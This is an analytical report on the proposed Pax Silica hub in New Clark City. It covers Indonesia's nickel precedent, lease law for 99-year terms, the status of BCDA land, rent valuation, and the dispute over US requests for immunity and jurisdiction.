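Indonesia's nickel policy tests whether a mineral exporter can force a move into higher-value production. The country banned exports of raw nickel in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in 2020, so companies that wanted the ore had to process it in Indonesia. Nickel-related exports rose from about $6 billion in 2013 to nearly $30 billion in 2022, according to the Lowy Institute. Higher prices explain some of that increase, but Indonesia also built a large processing industry within a decade.

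This supports the Philippine government's belief that processing can raise export earnings quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the hub would do so. Indonesia had leverage because it banned ore exports, which Pax Silica does not require the Philippines to do. Philippine legislators dropped a similar ban from a mining bill in 2025. Miners can therefore keep shipping ore to whoever pays most, including Indonesian smelters, which now buy from the Philippines.

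Some of Indonesia's experience also supports the critics. Chinese companies own most of the country's smelting capacity, so much of the profit and know-how belongs to foreigners, and IBON predicts the same for Tarlac. The Lowy Institute itself mentions land conflicts and capture by oligarchs.

Nickel has not led Indonesia to chips either. Its new industry makes stainless steel and battery materials. In the OECD's comparison of value added in semiconductors, Indonesia ranks behind the Philippines, which has no such nickel industry. Those figures largely predate the boom, but refining ore and packaging chips also require different skills and serve different customers. The Lowy Institute wants a "clear ladder" from mineral processing to semiconductors, but Indonesia has not yet moved from one to the other. Malaysia is a better guide for the electronics half of the plan. It too began with assembly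 and testing, and Balaoing-Pelkmans describes how its national strategy now funds chip design, advanced packaging and local suppliers.

### What delivery depends on

Chip companies in the Philippines already struggle to find experienced staff. In a 2019–20 survey cited by the OECD, electronics employers called 92.3 per cent of their management vacancies hard to fill. Companies said a new engineer needs two to three years of training to become fully productive, and some said employees leave at about that point, often for better pay abroad. A tenant at the hub would face the same shortage and might hire engineers away from companies in Calabarzon, which would not increase the national supply.

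One past effort to fix this, a programme called MYPAD, developed courses in microelectronics and linked universities with chip companies, but it lost momentum for lack of steady institutional support, according to Balaoing-Pelkmans. The government's semiconductor advisory council has 12 members, and one represents the private sector. Chip designers, who do the work the country most wants to expand, have no meaningful say on the council.

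Local suppliers need long-term finance, because learning to meet a chipmaker's standards takes years, and they need good roads. Companies told the OECD that a rough journey can put high-precision packaging machines out of calibration. The Philippines has about one-eighth as much paved road for its size as Vietnam. The American master lessee would build roads inside the hub, but most of a supplier's route would be outside it.

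Permits will also take time. Every part of the project needs an environmental compliance certificate before construction starts, SunStar reports. Bingcang expects technical, legal and commercial talks as well as detailed planning, which several agencies would then review.

Each of those approvals is also an opportunity for corruption. In the flood-control scandal of 2025, auditors inspected 8,000 projects and confirmed that 421 of them, about one in 19, were "ghosts" that the government had paid for but nobody had built. The Lowy Institute argues that what officials and their allies do with corrupt gains matters more than how much they take. In Indonesia they put much of the money back into industrial parks that opened, while in the Philippines they built nothing with it.

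This risk is lower for the hub's buildings, because private investors are supposed to pay for them and would notice if a factory were not built. It is greater in public works around the site, such as access roads and drainage, and in decisions about who gets land, permits and tax breaks.

### Proposed terms for technology transfer

Several experts want Manila to write its demands into the agreement before it signs. Speakers at a University of Asia and the Pacific lecture on 7 August said the country should get firm commitments on technology, skills and local value before it supports the plan, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH told to seek tech transfer, skilled jobs under Pax Silica* (2026). The main proposals are:

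- **Engineering work:** Balaoing-Pelkmans suggests incentives for investors to use Filipino engineering services, together with joint research and a gradual handover of more advanced functions to local companies.
- **Training and hiring:** Both she and the Lowy Institute want investors to commit to developing Filipino workers.
- **Ownership:** Africa wants joint ventures and Filipino shareholders, with technology transfer as a legal requirement.
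- **Local inputs:** Africa would also make foreign companies buy more of their supplies in the Philippines.
- **Government purchasing:** Africa and Balaoing-Pelkmans both want the state to buy from Filipino producers. She gives the example of locally made catheters that have passed clinical tests but cost more than imports.

Africa's terms would be the hardest to win. World Trade Organization rules generally bar governments from requiring investors to buy local goods, and chip companies guard their technology closely. Incentives for using local engineers are easier to defend, and they fit what Filipino companies can already do. Balaoing-Pelkmans warns that foreign investors will resist even these obligations unless they believe the government will pay for the training and research needed to make local partners useful.

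## How could Philippine land be leased to the United States for up to 99 years?

Venzon and Calonzo reported on 11 June 2026, after interviewing Bingcang, that Manila "has an option to offer up to a 99-year lease to the US". Bingcang was probably describing a legal limit rather than an offer. Since January 2026, foreign investors have been able to lease private land in the Philippines for up to 99 years.

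In July the BCDA instead described the tenants as foreign investors in the hub, who might lease land for up to 99 years (Ramirez, 2026, *Pax Silica investors may lease New Clark land for 99 years*). The long lease could therefore go to the US government, to a company that develops the whole site, or to each factory owner. Philippine law makes some of these arrangements much easier than others.

### Two accounts of the rent

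The Wall Street Journal reported in April that the United States would get a rent-free two-year lease, renewable for 99 years. In May, a newspaper column, Newswav's *Pax Silica, 4,000 acres, US rules*, attributed reports of a rent-free special regime to US officials. Stuart Santiago's blog post *Pax Silica Ph* still described a two-year lease renewable for 99 years, but the terms had become worse for the Philippines in OpinYon's *What’s samlang about Pax Silica*, which said that the government would give the complex to the Americans free for 99 years and that the contract might be renewed after that.

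The BCDA describes terms that match the preliminary term sheet and are less favorable to the United States. After the two rent-free years, the United States would pay an annual rent that the two sides have yet to set, according to The Manila Times' *US-led AI hub to rise in New Clark City* (2026).

Both accounts include two rent-free years. The Journal describes them as a separate first lease, and the BCDA describes them as a grace period at the start of a longer one. These may well be the same arrangement, in which the United States holds the site for two years while it plans and negotiates, then takes a long lease and pays rent. Helberg spoke in May of a two-year window for negotiations, and Pacific Forum's *Operationalizing Pax Silica as the economic anchor of the US-Philippine alliance* (2026) describes the free period as time for "pre-development and planning".

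It is not clear when the two rent-free years begin. If they began with the term sheet in April 2026, they will end at about the time Bingcang expects construction to start. That would cost the BCDA little, because the site would still be undeveloped, unless other tenants wanted it. If the two years begin only when the parties sign the lease, they could cover much of the construction, and the BCDA might not receive any rent until 2029 or later.

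### What the constitution and the Investors' Lease Act allow

The 1987 constitution bars foreigners from owning land, except by inheritance. They may lease it, but a lease can give the tenant so many rights that the courts treat it as a transfer of ownership. In *Philippine Banking Corporation v. Lui She* (1967), decided under an earlier constitution with a similar ban, the Supreme Court annulled contracts that gave a Chinese tenant in Manila a 99-year lease and a 50-year option to buy. The judges objected to the combination because it left the Filipino owner with hardly any control over the property. They accepted that a foreigner could lease land for a "reasonable period" but did not define one. A 99-year lease with no option to buy would be easier to defend, though a court could also consider the hub tenant's other rights.

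The Congress of the Philippines' *Investors' Lease Act* (1993) let foreign investors lease private land for 50 years, renewable once for up to 25. The Congress of the Philippines' *Republic Act No. 12252* (2025), which Marcos signed that September, raised the investors' limit to 99 years in total. An older decree still limits foreigners who lease land without investing in the country to 25 years, renewable once for another 25, according to PTV News' *Foreign investors allowed to lease lands for 99 years*.

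| Legal basis | Who can lease what | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution, Article XII, section 3 | Private corporations, up to 1,000 hectares of public-domain land | 25 years, plus 25 |
| Presidential Decree 471 | Foreigners without a qualifying investment, private land | 25 years, plus 25 |
| Investors' Lease Act, 1993 | Foreign investors, private land | 50 years, plus 25 |
| Investors' Lease Act, as amended in 2025 | Foreign investors, private land | 99 years in total |

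The detailed rules took effect on 4 January 2026, according to GMA Integrated News' *PH extends land lease terms for foreign investors to 99 years* (2025). The BCDA offered the site to Helberg three months later, so the new limit does not look like a concession for the hub. But the BCDA took a close interest in the law. It hosted the signing of the rules in New Clark City, according to InsiderPH's *DTI, LRA sign rules for 99-year Investors' Lease Act*, and Bingcang had already told Inquirer that the change would "boost the competitive advantage of BCDA-administered properties".

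The amendment also lets a landlord give up the chance to reconsider a lease after 50 years. Under the 1993 Act, both sides had to agree to any renewal at that point, even if the contract gave the tenant an option to renew, and the tenant had to show that it had contributed to the country's society and economy. Those rules remain, but a landlord can now avoid them by signing for 99 years at the outset. The hub's term sheet requires both sides to consent to any renewal, so a first term of 50 years would let a Philippine government in the 2070s take the land back by refusing to renew.

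This law does not allow the two governments to agree to a lease of more than 99 years, which OpinYon feared they might do. A longer lease is void from the start, and both parties risk a fine of 1 million to 10 million pesos or six months to six years in prison.

#### Conditions on the tenant

The Act permits many uses, including industrial estates, factories, processing plants and commercial development, so the hub's planned industries fit. The tenant must have an investment that a Philippine agency has approved and registered. The tenant may lease only as much land as that investment reasonably requires and may use the land only for that investment.

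The limit on area could be a problem for a single lease of all 1,620 hectares. It is hard to show that a project needs that much land without a development plan, and investors had still not submitted one in August.

The parties must also enter the lease in the local land registry, with a definite starting date, a maximum length and an exact description of the plot. The previous law had no such requirement, according to NDV Law's guide *The Philippines Liberalizes the Lease of Private Lands by Foreign Investors*. Registration makes the lease binding on third parties, and only a legal proceeding brought directly for that purpose can then change or cancel it. This gives investors some of the protection Bingcang wants when he says the hub's contract "should transcend several administrations".

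A tenant can sell the lease or use it as security for a loan. A foreign buyer must keep to the same limits on land use, but the Act does not restrict the buyer's nationality. The 1994 rules required official approval before a tenant transferred a lease to another foreigner, but the text of the amended Act does not. Unless the hub's own contracts restrict resale, an American company could in principle sell its lease to a Chinese one, which would defeat much of the purpose of Pax Silica.

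#### How the lease could end early

The lease ends automatically if the tenant withdraws the investment or uses the land for an unauthorised purpose. Withdrawal means abandoning the project or failing to operate it for three years in a row, under a definition from 1993 that the amendment left in place.

If the project has not begun within three years of signing, the responsible agency must ask the tenant to explain and can give it more time. The tenant can lose its rights only if it still fails to start, and only after a hearing. Under the 1994 rules, the trade secretary or the BCDA's chairman could cancel a lease once the three years had passed. The more lenient rule would help the hub, because Bingcang expects its first phase to take three to five years.

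The President can also impose a shorter lease on investors in vital services or critical infrastructure, for reasons of national security or development priorities. This requires a recommendation from the Fiscal Incentives Review Board, which oversees tax breaks for investors, or from another agency. The rule might cover a power plant at the hub but probably not an ordinary electronics factory. The Act does not make clear whether the President could shorten a lease already signed. American investors would have good reason to ask that the framework agreement settle this.

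### Does the BCDA's land count as private?

The Investors' Lease Act covers only private land, and the BCDA is a state company. Responding to concerns about Indigenous land, Bingcang said in July that the site was titled to the BCDA, "so it's a public land", Campued reported. He probably meant only that the state owns it. But if the site were public land in the constitutional sense, the Act would not apply.

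Philippine law separates the public domain from patrimonial property, which the state holds much as a private owner would and can sell or lease. The Philippine Department of Trade and Industry's 1994 *Implementing Rules and Regulations of Republic Act No. 7652* count the patrimonial property of state companies, including the "Bases Conversion arms", as private land. An executive order by President Fidel Ramos cited the same definition when it gave Filipino investors the privileges that foreign tenants already had on BCDA land. The government has thus treated former base land as private for this purpose since the 1990s.

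The Philippine Supreme Court's 2003 ruling in *Chavez vs. Public Estates Authority* further supports the BCDA. The agency that held reclaimed land in Manila Bay argued that its position was similar to the BCDA's. The court disagreed, saying that Republic Act 7227, the 1992 law that created the BCDA, had reclassified "specific military reservations" as patrimonial property, while the reclaimed land was still public domain.

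But the ruling does not settle whether the hub site in Tarlac is patrimonial. The judges mentioned the BCDA only to distinguish it from the agency in the case and did not discuss the land that became New Clark City. They also held that the reclaimed islands were public domain even though the agency had certificates of title in its name. Bingcang therefore needs more than the BCDA's title to show that the hub site is patrimonial.

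Another weakness in the BCDA's position is that the definition of private land comes from the rules, not the Act, and a department cannot use its rules to extend a law beyond what Congress passed. Officials wrote new rules in December 2025, so the BCDA's case depends partly on whether the new rules keep the old definition.

The constitution would impose much tighter limits if a court found that the site was part of the public domain. A private corporation could lease at most 1,000 hectares for 25 years, with one renewal of up to 25 years, so its lease could last only about half of the planned 99 years. Most factories could still fit within those limits, but the plan to lease the whole hub to one master lessee could not, at least if that lessee were a private company.

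The BCDA probably has the better argument, because the old rules, the executive order and the court's remarks all support it. The Justice Department has apparently not published an opinion on the hub site, so the classification of the land is still unsettled.

### Limits in the BCDA's own law

The lease's other legal basis is the BCDA law. It gives the agency a general power to lease and sell property "at fair market value", according to *Bases Conversion and Development Act of 1992*, Jur.ph's summary of the law as Congress first passed it.

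The two rent-free years may conflict with that wording. Landlords often waive rent while a tenant builds, and the BCDA could argue that the rent over the whole lease will reflect the market. But it has described the rent-free period as an "unconditional" contribution to economic cooperation with the United States, which sounds more like a gift between governments than a commercial discount. Daily Tribune reported Bingcang's assurance that the Americans will get no special treatment, which would be easier to accept if other developers could get the same terms. TNW describes the rent-free period as generous but not exceptional for special economic zones in Southeast Asia.

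The 1992 law also gave the BCDA a life of 50 years from its organisation, which would end in about 2042. Unless Congress extends that, a 99-year lease signed in 2027 would run for more than eight decades after the BCDA ceased to exist. The lease would not necessarily lapse, because another state body could take over the land and the contract. But the lease should name a successor, since the BCDA is supposed to approve tenants and punish breaches for the full term.

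Under the 1994 rules, when the BCDA signs a lease as landlord, its signature also counts as the approval that the Investors' Lease Act required. The agency promoting the hub would therefore have approved its own lease, without a separate decision by the trade department.

### Who would the tenant be?

Bingcang's statement in June and the BCDA's in July can both be true if the United States becomes master lessee, as officials proposed in April. The US government would lease the land for up to 99 years, and companies would sublease plots for the rest of that term. Each sublease would need the BCDA's consent and its own entry in the land registry.

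But it is doubtful that a foreign government can use the Investors' Lease Act. The 1994 rules, however, define a foreign investor as any individual or "juridical" entity that is not a Philippine national, and Mondaq's *Republic Act No. 12252*, a note by a Philippine law firm, describes foreign investors similarly. A state is a legal person, so these definitions do not clearly exclude it.

The definition of investing is harder to satisfy. It requires an equity investment, made by bringing foreign currency or other assets into the country and registering with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Philippine companies regulator. The State Department does not normally make such investments. If the United States did not qualify as an investor, the older decree might limit its lease to 25 years, renewable for another 25.

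The two governments could avoid the problem by setting up a company in the Philippines as master lessee. The company could be owned by the US government or a private developer, and it could register its investment in the usual way. Suing it over unpaid rent would also be easier than suing a foreign state, although Washington's requests for immunity have made even that uncertain. Alternatively, the BCDA could lease each plot directly to the company that will use it. Each tenant could then show much more easily that it needs the land, but Washington would lose the control over the site that a master lessee would have.

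The laws officials have cited do not settle the question. In May, Bingcang cited the Investors' Lease Act and the BCDA law to one group of reporters. On the same day, he cited the Special Economic Zone Act and the BCDA law to another group, according to The Straits Times' *Philippines rejects special US status for planned Luzon industrial hub* (2026). The zone law mainly covers how companies operate and what incentives they get, so it does not explain how a foreign government could hold land for 99 years. A column in BusinessWorld complained that officials had already made commitments on rent while the "legal architecture remains unclear to the public".

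### What 99 years would be worth

The length of the lease matters much less for the rent than one might expect, because payments in the distant future are worth little today. If a tenant pays the same rent R every year for n years, the present value of the lease at a discount rate r is:

R × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

At a discount rate of 8 per cent, 100 pesos due in 99 years is worth about 5 centavos today. The table gives the present value of two possible leases, in years of rent, and of the first two years' payments.

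| | At 8% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 75-year lease | 12.46 | 29.70 |
| 99-year lease | 12.49 | 31.55 |
| First two years of rent | 1.78 | 1.91 |

At a discount rate of 8 per cent, two rent-free years would cost the BCDA about 14 per cent of the value of a 99-year lease, while extending a lease from 75 to 99 years would add only 0.3 per cent to its value. At 3 per cent, the rent-free years would cost about 6 per cent and the extension would add about the same.

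The BCDA forecasts 60 billion pesos in rent over 25 years, an average of 2.4 billion a year, or about 150 pesos for each square metre of the site. As a rough estimate, at that rent and a discount rate of 8 per cent, the two rent-free years are worth 4.3 billion pesos today (about $75 million). The rent from the last 24 years of a 99-year lease is worth about 80 million pesos today ($1.4 million).

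A flat rent for 99 years would be a bad deal for the Philippines, because inflation of 3 per cent a year would cut the rent's buying power by about 95 per cent by the end. If the rent rose by 5 per cent a year, the lease would be worth two and a half times as much as a flat-rent lease at the 8 per cent discount rate. The extra 24 years would then matter about as much as they do in the 3 per cent column. The clause on rent increases therefore matters far more to the BCDA's income than the choice between 75 and 99 years.

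The length of the lease matters more for control of the land. A 75-year lease signed in 2027 would end in 2102, and a 99-year lease in 2126. For those extra 24 years, or four presidential terms, the Philippines could not use the land for anything else unless the tenant agreed or broke the contract. The lease would also have to specify who owns the factories, roads and power lines when it ends.

A Philippine Senate bill to extend the limit to 99 years argued that the existing rules were scaring away large investments that depend on stable use of land. The extra years add little value when the lease is signed, but investors gain more from them late in the lease. After 60 years, a tenant with a 75-year lease has only 15 years left, while one with a 99-year lease has 39. At a discount rate of 8 per cent and with a constant annual benefit from the land, the longer remaining period is worth almost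 40 per cent more. That would make it easier to sell a factory on the land or borrow to rebuild it.

### Leases in neighbouring countries and at Clark

TNW's *US-Philippines AI hub could draw $10bn, with a 99-year lease* (2026) calls 99 years an unusually long commitment. TFA's *99-Year Foreign Investor Land Lease Puts PH at Par With Asian Neighbors* reports that the Philippine Economic Zone Authority disagrees and lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Cambodia as countries with similar policies.

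That comparison is only partly right. Leases of 99 years are common in Malaysia, and Thailand allows 50 years plus 49 in its Eastern Economic Corridor, an industrial zone southeast of Bangkok. In Singapore, 99-year leases are common for housing, but new industrial land is usually offered for 30 years or less. Vietnam, which Bingcang saw as a rival for the hub, normally limits investors to 50 years, or 70 for some projects, so the Philippines' old limit of 75 years was longer.

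A 99-year limit on leases to private investors is long for Southeast Asia, but not extraordinary. A foreign government leasing a whole industrial district for that long would be much more unusual. The length is also politically sensitive in the Philippines because the 1947 agreement on US military bases originally had a 99-year term.

The earlier projects at Clark that Bingcang used as a comparison are not precedents for a 99-year lease either. Under the 1993 Act, foreign companies could lease land there for at most 75 years. The consortium that runs Clark's airport, which includes Singapore's Changi, has a 25-year contract for a single facility. A 99-year lease of the hub would last almost four times as long as the airport contract and cover about a sixth of New Clark City.

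## Whose law would apply inside the hub?

Philippine law would apply by default. Article 14 of the Civil Code makes criminal and public-safety laws binding on everyone in the country, subject only to international law and treaties. The two governments have not signed a treaty that exempts the hub. But the United States has asked for special status there, and the framework agreement could still address it.

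### The American request and the Philippine refusal

The dispute began with a Wall Street Journal report in April, when the Philippines joined Pax Silica. According to the extract in Slashdot's *US To Create High-Tech Manufacturing Zone In Philippines*, the report described a hub run under US common law, with the same kind of immunity as an embassy. The Journal had interviewed Helberg, but this description is in the reporters' own words. The report presented the special status as part of a deal the two sides had just signed.

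Within a week the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, had repeated the claim as fact, according to Manila Bulletin's *Luzon economic security zone could lift Philippines up supply chain ladder* (2026). On 24 April Rodolfo and Bingcang showed reporters the preliminary term sheet and said it gave up no sovereignty over the land, Manila Bulletin reported. Before Helberg's May visit, Bingcang also said in a television interview that Philippine law would cover the site, according to Pampanga News Now's *BCDA assures PH place in high value chain in Pax Silica*.

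The two sides contradicted each other in public on 18 May, when Helberg toured New Clark City. In his prepared speech, he said the hub would join "the predictability and certainty of American law" to Asia's speed and scale, according to GMA News' *US eyes PH role in 'economic security zone'*. He then told reporters that the governments would negotiate "the best way to enhance investor protections in the hub". He indicated that one option was to designate the site as diplomatic property, according to Manila Bulletin's *US wants American law to govern new Philippine AI hub* (2026).

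Bingcang had already rejected that option. "That's their request, but we did not agree to that," he said the same day, quoted in The Global Filipino Magazine's *PH rejects US bid for diplomatic immunity*. He promised a regular business contract and said the Justice Department had validated the legal framework. Three days later, Helberg told Reuters he expected a deal "sooner rather than later", according to The Manila Times' *US, PH to reach deal on economic security zone soon* (2026).

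Helberg later said the immunity reports were taken out of context, according to Pacific Forum, but that can't fully explain them, because Bingcang confirmed that Washington had made the request. The Journal probably reported what the Americans wanted but mistakenly treated it as agreed.

In a July interview, Helberg responded to suggestions that the hub could erode Manila's jurisdiction. Seth (2026), in *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*, introduces the interview by saying that Helberg "gives a commitment to the Philippines". A commitment made in an interview would bind Washington only if the framework agreement repeated it. Two weeks before the interview, Bingcang said the agreement would meet "the requirements of the Philippine side", BusinessWorld reported.

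Manila's latest position is to reject both US law and diplomatic immunity for the hub. Washington still wants stronger protection for investors, and Helberg has offered reassurance on sovereignty. According to Smith, the hub's governance was still undecided on 23 November.

### Sovereignty, jurisdiction and immunity

People on both sides of the argument often use "sovereignty" for several different legal questions. ASIL, the American Society of International Law, separates the immunities of states, diplomats and international organisations in its guidance on court cases, and treats the choice of a foreign law as another matter again. For the hub, six terms matter:

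- Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority over its territory. The Philippines would keep it under every proposal so far, because neither government has suggested ceding the land.
- Ownership is a property right. The BCDA can own the site and an American company can own a factory on it without any change in who governs the place.
- Jurisdiction is a state's power to make rules, decide cases and enforce the results. Two states can have it over the same act. An American executive who bribed an official in Tarlac would break Philippine law and also the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act.
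- Immunity of persons prevents a court from trying people whom the law still binds. Diplomats have it, and the government that sent them can waive it. States have a separate immunity of their own.
- Inviolability of premises keeps the host country's officers out of a building unless the occupant lets them in.
- Choice of law is a contract clause that names the law governing the contract. A lease could name New York law and leave Philippine taxes, police powers and labour rights as they are.

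Bingcang's assurance that Manila would cede no sovereignty is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a country can keep sovereignty over a place while giving up most of its jurisdiction there. But agreeing to a New York law clause in a lease would concede much less than the phrase "American law" suggests.

"US common law" is also an unclear request. Judges develop common law through their decisions, and in the United States most contract, property and injury law is state law. The governments would have to choose a state's law or write a code for the hub, and then decide which courts would apply it. Crimes, taxes and pollution would need legislation as well.

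Extraterritoriality is the older word for a full exemption from local law and courts. The World Socialist Web Site's *Washington's Pax Silica and the return of extraterritoriality in the Philippines* compares the American request to the treaty ports of nineteenth-century China. The United States won such rights there in the 1844 Treaty of Wangxia, so Americans accused of crimes in China were tried by American consuls. From 1906 to 1943, a US Court for China in Shanghai also applied American law. The Journal's description of the hub as the first arrangement of its kind is therefore doubtful.

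The comparison helps explain the legal mechanism more than the politics. Foreign powers extracted those rights from a weakened China, whereas Manila has so far been able to refuse. Jurisdiction under the Chinese system also depended on a person's nationality, while the request for the hub covers a place and everyone in it.

### What embassy status would change

An embassy stands on the host country's territory, so the World Socialist Web Site is wrong to call the US embassy in Manila "sovereign American territory under international law". Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, lived in Ecuador's embassy in London for almost seven years. British police needed Ecuador's permission to enter, but after Ecuador invited them inside in 2019, they arrested him there under British law.

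The rules on diplomatic immunity come from the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which the United States and the Philippines have both joined. Diplomats must generally obey local law, including traffic laws, according to *Privileges and Immunities of Foreign Officials and Diplomatic Premises* (2025), a legal commentary. Their immunity mainly limits the host country's ability to enforce its law against them. They are also exempt from most taxes and from jury and military service.

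If the whole hub had an embassy's status, it would change the work of several Philippine authorities:

- Police could not enter without American consent, even to investigate a death. They could still arrest a suspect without immunity outside the gate.
- Courts could hear cases against people and companies without immunity, but a sheriff could not go in to seize machinery for an unpaid judgment.
- Labour inspectors would lose their power to enter a workplace and check its payroll whenever people are working there.
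- Tax officers could not go in to examine the books. Mission premises are exempt from property tax, though Filipino employees would still owe income tax. The withholding tax that the BCDA expects from the hub would depend on payrolls that officials could not inspect on the spot.

A factory would not qualify for this protection under the convention. The convention protects premises that a diplomatic mission uses for its official work, and it bars diplomats from doing business for personal profit in the host country. The two governments would need a separate agreement to extend the same protection to a chip packager.

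The BCDA's proposal confuses the matter. Its "Coordination Office", which covers the whole site, would be a "principal bilateral facility", according to Daily Tribune (2026). The office's tasks would include coordinating mineral supply, planning industry and infrastructure, and mobilising investment and private capital. These government functions fit badly with Bingcang's description of an ordinary commercial contract.

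An easy compromise would be to limit diplomatic protection to an actual office. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations allows a mission to open offices outside the capital if the host country agrees, so a building for State Department staff could be protected while the factories around it were not. Neither government has publicly proposed this, but the Philippines would give up little by agreeing to it.

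### The Philippine legal position

Officials have cited three laws at different times. One of them, the Special Economic Zone Act of 1995, lets companies import materials duty-free if they export what they make. The act calls a zone a "separate customs territory", but this applies only to goods, and workers and factories remain under national law.

Labour law applies too. The Act caps foreign supervisors, technical staff and advisers at 5 per cent of a company's workforce unless the labour secretary allows more. Bingcang expects foreigners to fill about 10 per cent of the hub's jobs, so some tenants might need that permission. He has also said investors could get incentives under CREATE MORE, a 2024 tax law, and perhaps further help through their leases.

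In May Bingcang said the hub would be subject only to the BCDA law and the Investors' Lease Act. Neither law replaces the Labour Code, the tax code or environmental law, so he cannot have meant this literally. The two laws are the basis for the contract, and the rest of Philippine law applies because the hub is in the Philippines.

Bingcang also argued that special status would exceed the BCDA's mandate and could end the project before construction began. Pacific Forum adds that refusing that status keeps the hub within existing law and avoids the need for Congress to act. Bingcang's claim about the mandate is sound, because the BCDA cannot grant diplomatic immunity. The president could still negotiate a treaty, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. A future administration could also reopen the question.

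The Management Association of the Philippines backs the hub but wants everything in it to be subject to Philippine taxes, labour standards, environmental rules and courts, according to Interaksyon's *Business group backs Pax Silica, calls for sovereignty protections*.

#### State immunity would remain

Refusing diplomatic immunity does not remove the immunity that the United States has as a state, which matters if the US government becomes the master lessee. According to a separate opinion in the Philippine Supreme Court case *Most Rev. Pedro D. Arigo, et al. v. Scott H. Swift* (2014), this immunity covers governmental acts but not commercial ones. A foreign government normally asks the Philippine foreign ministry to endorse its claim of immunity before the court rules on it.

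In earlier cases, the Philippine Supreme Court distinguished between governmental and commercial activities at US bases. In 1985 it treated repairs to wharves at the Subic naval base as governmental, so a contractor could not sue the United States over them. Five years later, in *United States v. Guinto*, it found that barbershop concessions at Clark Air Base were commercial. In the same ruling it held that a cook dismissed from a US Air Force restaurant in Baguio could sue, but he lost because the judges accepted that he had contaminated the soup stock.

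In a 2012 case closer to the hub's situation, a Chinese state company claimed immunity in a dispute over a railway it was building for a BCDA subsidiary. The court rejected the claim because the project was commercial, and added that an agreement to arbitrate can waive immunity.

On these precedents, a builder with an unpaid bill could probably sue the American master lessee. But the more Washington describes the hub as a matter of national security, the easier it is to argue that its decisions there are governmental. The lease should expressly waive US immunity for claims arising from it.

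### Pacific Forum's comparison

In August, Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, published a side-by-side comparison of the two governments' frameworks by Rafael Munoz, a Philippine Army officer. Munoz identifies the main difference well, which is that Washington wants predictability for investors while Manila wants jobs within its existing law. But several rows compare things that are not equivalent.

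| Row | Philippine framework | US proposal | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Special Economic Zone Act and BCDA law | Pax Silica | The Philippine laws bind. The Pax Silica declaration does not, so it cannot be a legal basis for the zone. |
| Main objective | Foreign capital, growth and jobs | Supply chains less reliant on China | Fair, though Manila also wants to process its own minerals. |
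| Jurisdiction | Philippine laws and courts | Leadership by Helberg and the State Department | The US entry names who runs the proposal and leaves out whose courts would hear cases. |
| Land and leases | Investors' Lease Act, up to 99 years | Two rent-free years | These are parts of one land arrangement. The BCDA offered the rent-free years itself. |
| Status | Already in use across the country's zones | Described as agreed, with neither extraterritoriality nor immunity | Manila has refused both, but the governments have not signed an agreement that excludes them. |

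The jurisdiction and status rows could mislead readers most, because together they suggest that the State Department will run the zone and has formally dropped its request. Munoz is more careful in the text itself, writing that Washington sought immunity "unsuccessfully" and that Bingcang ruled it out.

### A chemical spill under four arrangements

Suppose a metal-plating plant in the hub leaks acid into a stream and kills the fish in ponds downstream. The plant belongs to a private American company, and the farmers who own the ponds want compensation.

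| Arrangement | Inspecting the plant | The farmers' claim |
|---|---|---|
| Philippine zone law | Environmental officers can enter and order the leak to stop | They sue in a Philippine court, and a sheriff can seize the company's assets if it does not pay |
| The same, with New York law and arbitration in the lease | No change | No change, because the farmers did not sign the lease |
| Embassy-style status | Officers need American consent to enter | The court cannot hear the case if the company has immunity and Washington keeps it. Otherwise the farmers can win but cannot seize equipment inside |
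| US law and courts | American officials, if Congress gives them the power | They sue in an American court, unless the governments set one up in Tarlac |

If the BCDA paid to clean the stream, arbitrators could later decide under the arbitration clause whether the tenant or the master lessee owed it the money.

State immunity has already blocked a lawsuit over environmental damage in the Philippines. In December 2012 the US embassy requested clearance for the minesweeper USS Guardian to visit Subic, according to the Supreme Court of the Philippines. The ship ran aground in January 2013 on Tubbataha Reef, a protected marine park. Campaigners sued American naval officers, but the court ruled in 2014 that the suit was in effect against the United States and that state immunity barred it. The court left compensation to diplomacy, and the United States paid about 87 million pesos (roughly $2 million)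 in 2015.

That outcome was better than nothing, but the government had to negotiate it, and the people who sued could not force payment. The government would have far less diplomatic leverage on behalf of fish farmers in Tarlac than in a case about a World Heritage reef. But a private plating plant, unlike a warship, is not a clear case of state activity, so only a special grant of immunity would put the farmers in the same position as those who sued.

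Under Philippine zone law, a worker with unpaid wages could take the claim to a labour tribunal, and an inspector could check the payroll. Under embassy-style status, the tribunal might still hear a claim against a private employer, but the inspector would need permission to enter the hub and the worker might have trouble collecting any award.

### The investors' case for certainty

American investors have good reasons to ask for more than a promise. According to Manila Bulletin's *High price of certainty in New Clark City* (2026), new Philippine administrations often review, renegotiate or cancel their predecessors' infrastructure contracts, and the courts are slow. The editorial adds that foreign policy swung from Beijing towards Washington with one change of president. It supports the BCDA's refusal but says that refusing will not by itself attract investors.

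The record supports the editorial. In 2003 the Supreme Court voided the contracts for a new terminal at Manila airport, and the government later took over the almost finished building. In 2019 the water company Manila Water won 7.4 billion pesos from the government in arbitration. President Rodrigo Duterte attacked the award and threatened the company, which then agreed not to collect. A company planning a plant that will run for decades has strong reason to consider these cases.

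Immunity would do little to address most of these fears, because it protects defendants, whereas an investor whose lease or permit the government has cancelled needs to bring a claim. Making the premises inviolable would help more, because officials could not enter and seize a plant. They could still hold up its power supply, its imports or its lorries outside the gate.

#### Arbitration

An arbitration clause would deal with contract disputes much more directly. The BCDA and its tenants could agree to arbitrate disputes in Singapore and apply New York law to the lease. Both countries belong to the New York Convention, under which courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitration awards with limited exceptions. Philippine law already allows such agreements, so the BCDA would not need new powers.

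Investors could have trouble collecting an award. A company that wins money from a Philippine state agency normally has to submit its claim to the Commission on Audit before it gets paid. A company with a business to protect in the Philippines may also decide not to enforce an award at all, as Manila Water did. Foreign investors with assets elsewhere would be in a stronger position, but they would still have a factory in Tarlac to protect.

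#### Investment treaties and insurance

An investment treaty lets a foreign company bring a claim against the host state, for example if the state expropriates its property. The United States has no such treaty with the Philippines. American companies can sometimes invest through a subsidiary in a country that has one, or the two governments could write similar protections into a new treaty.

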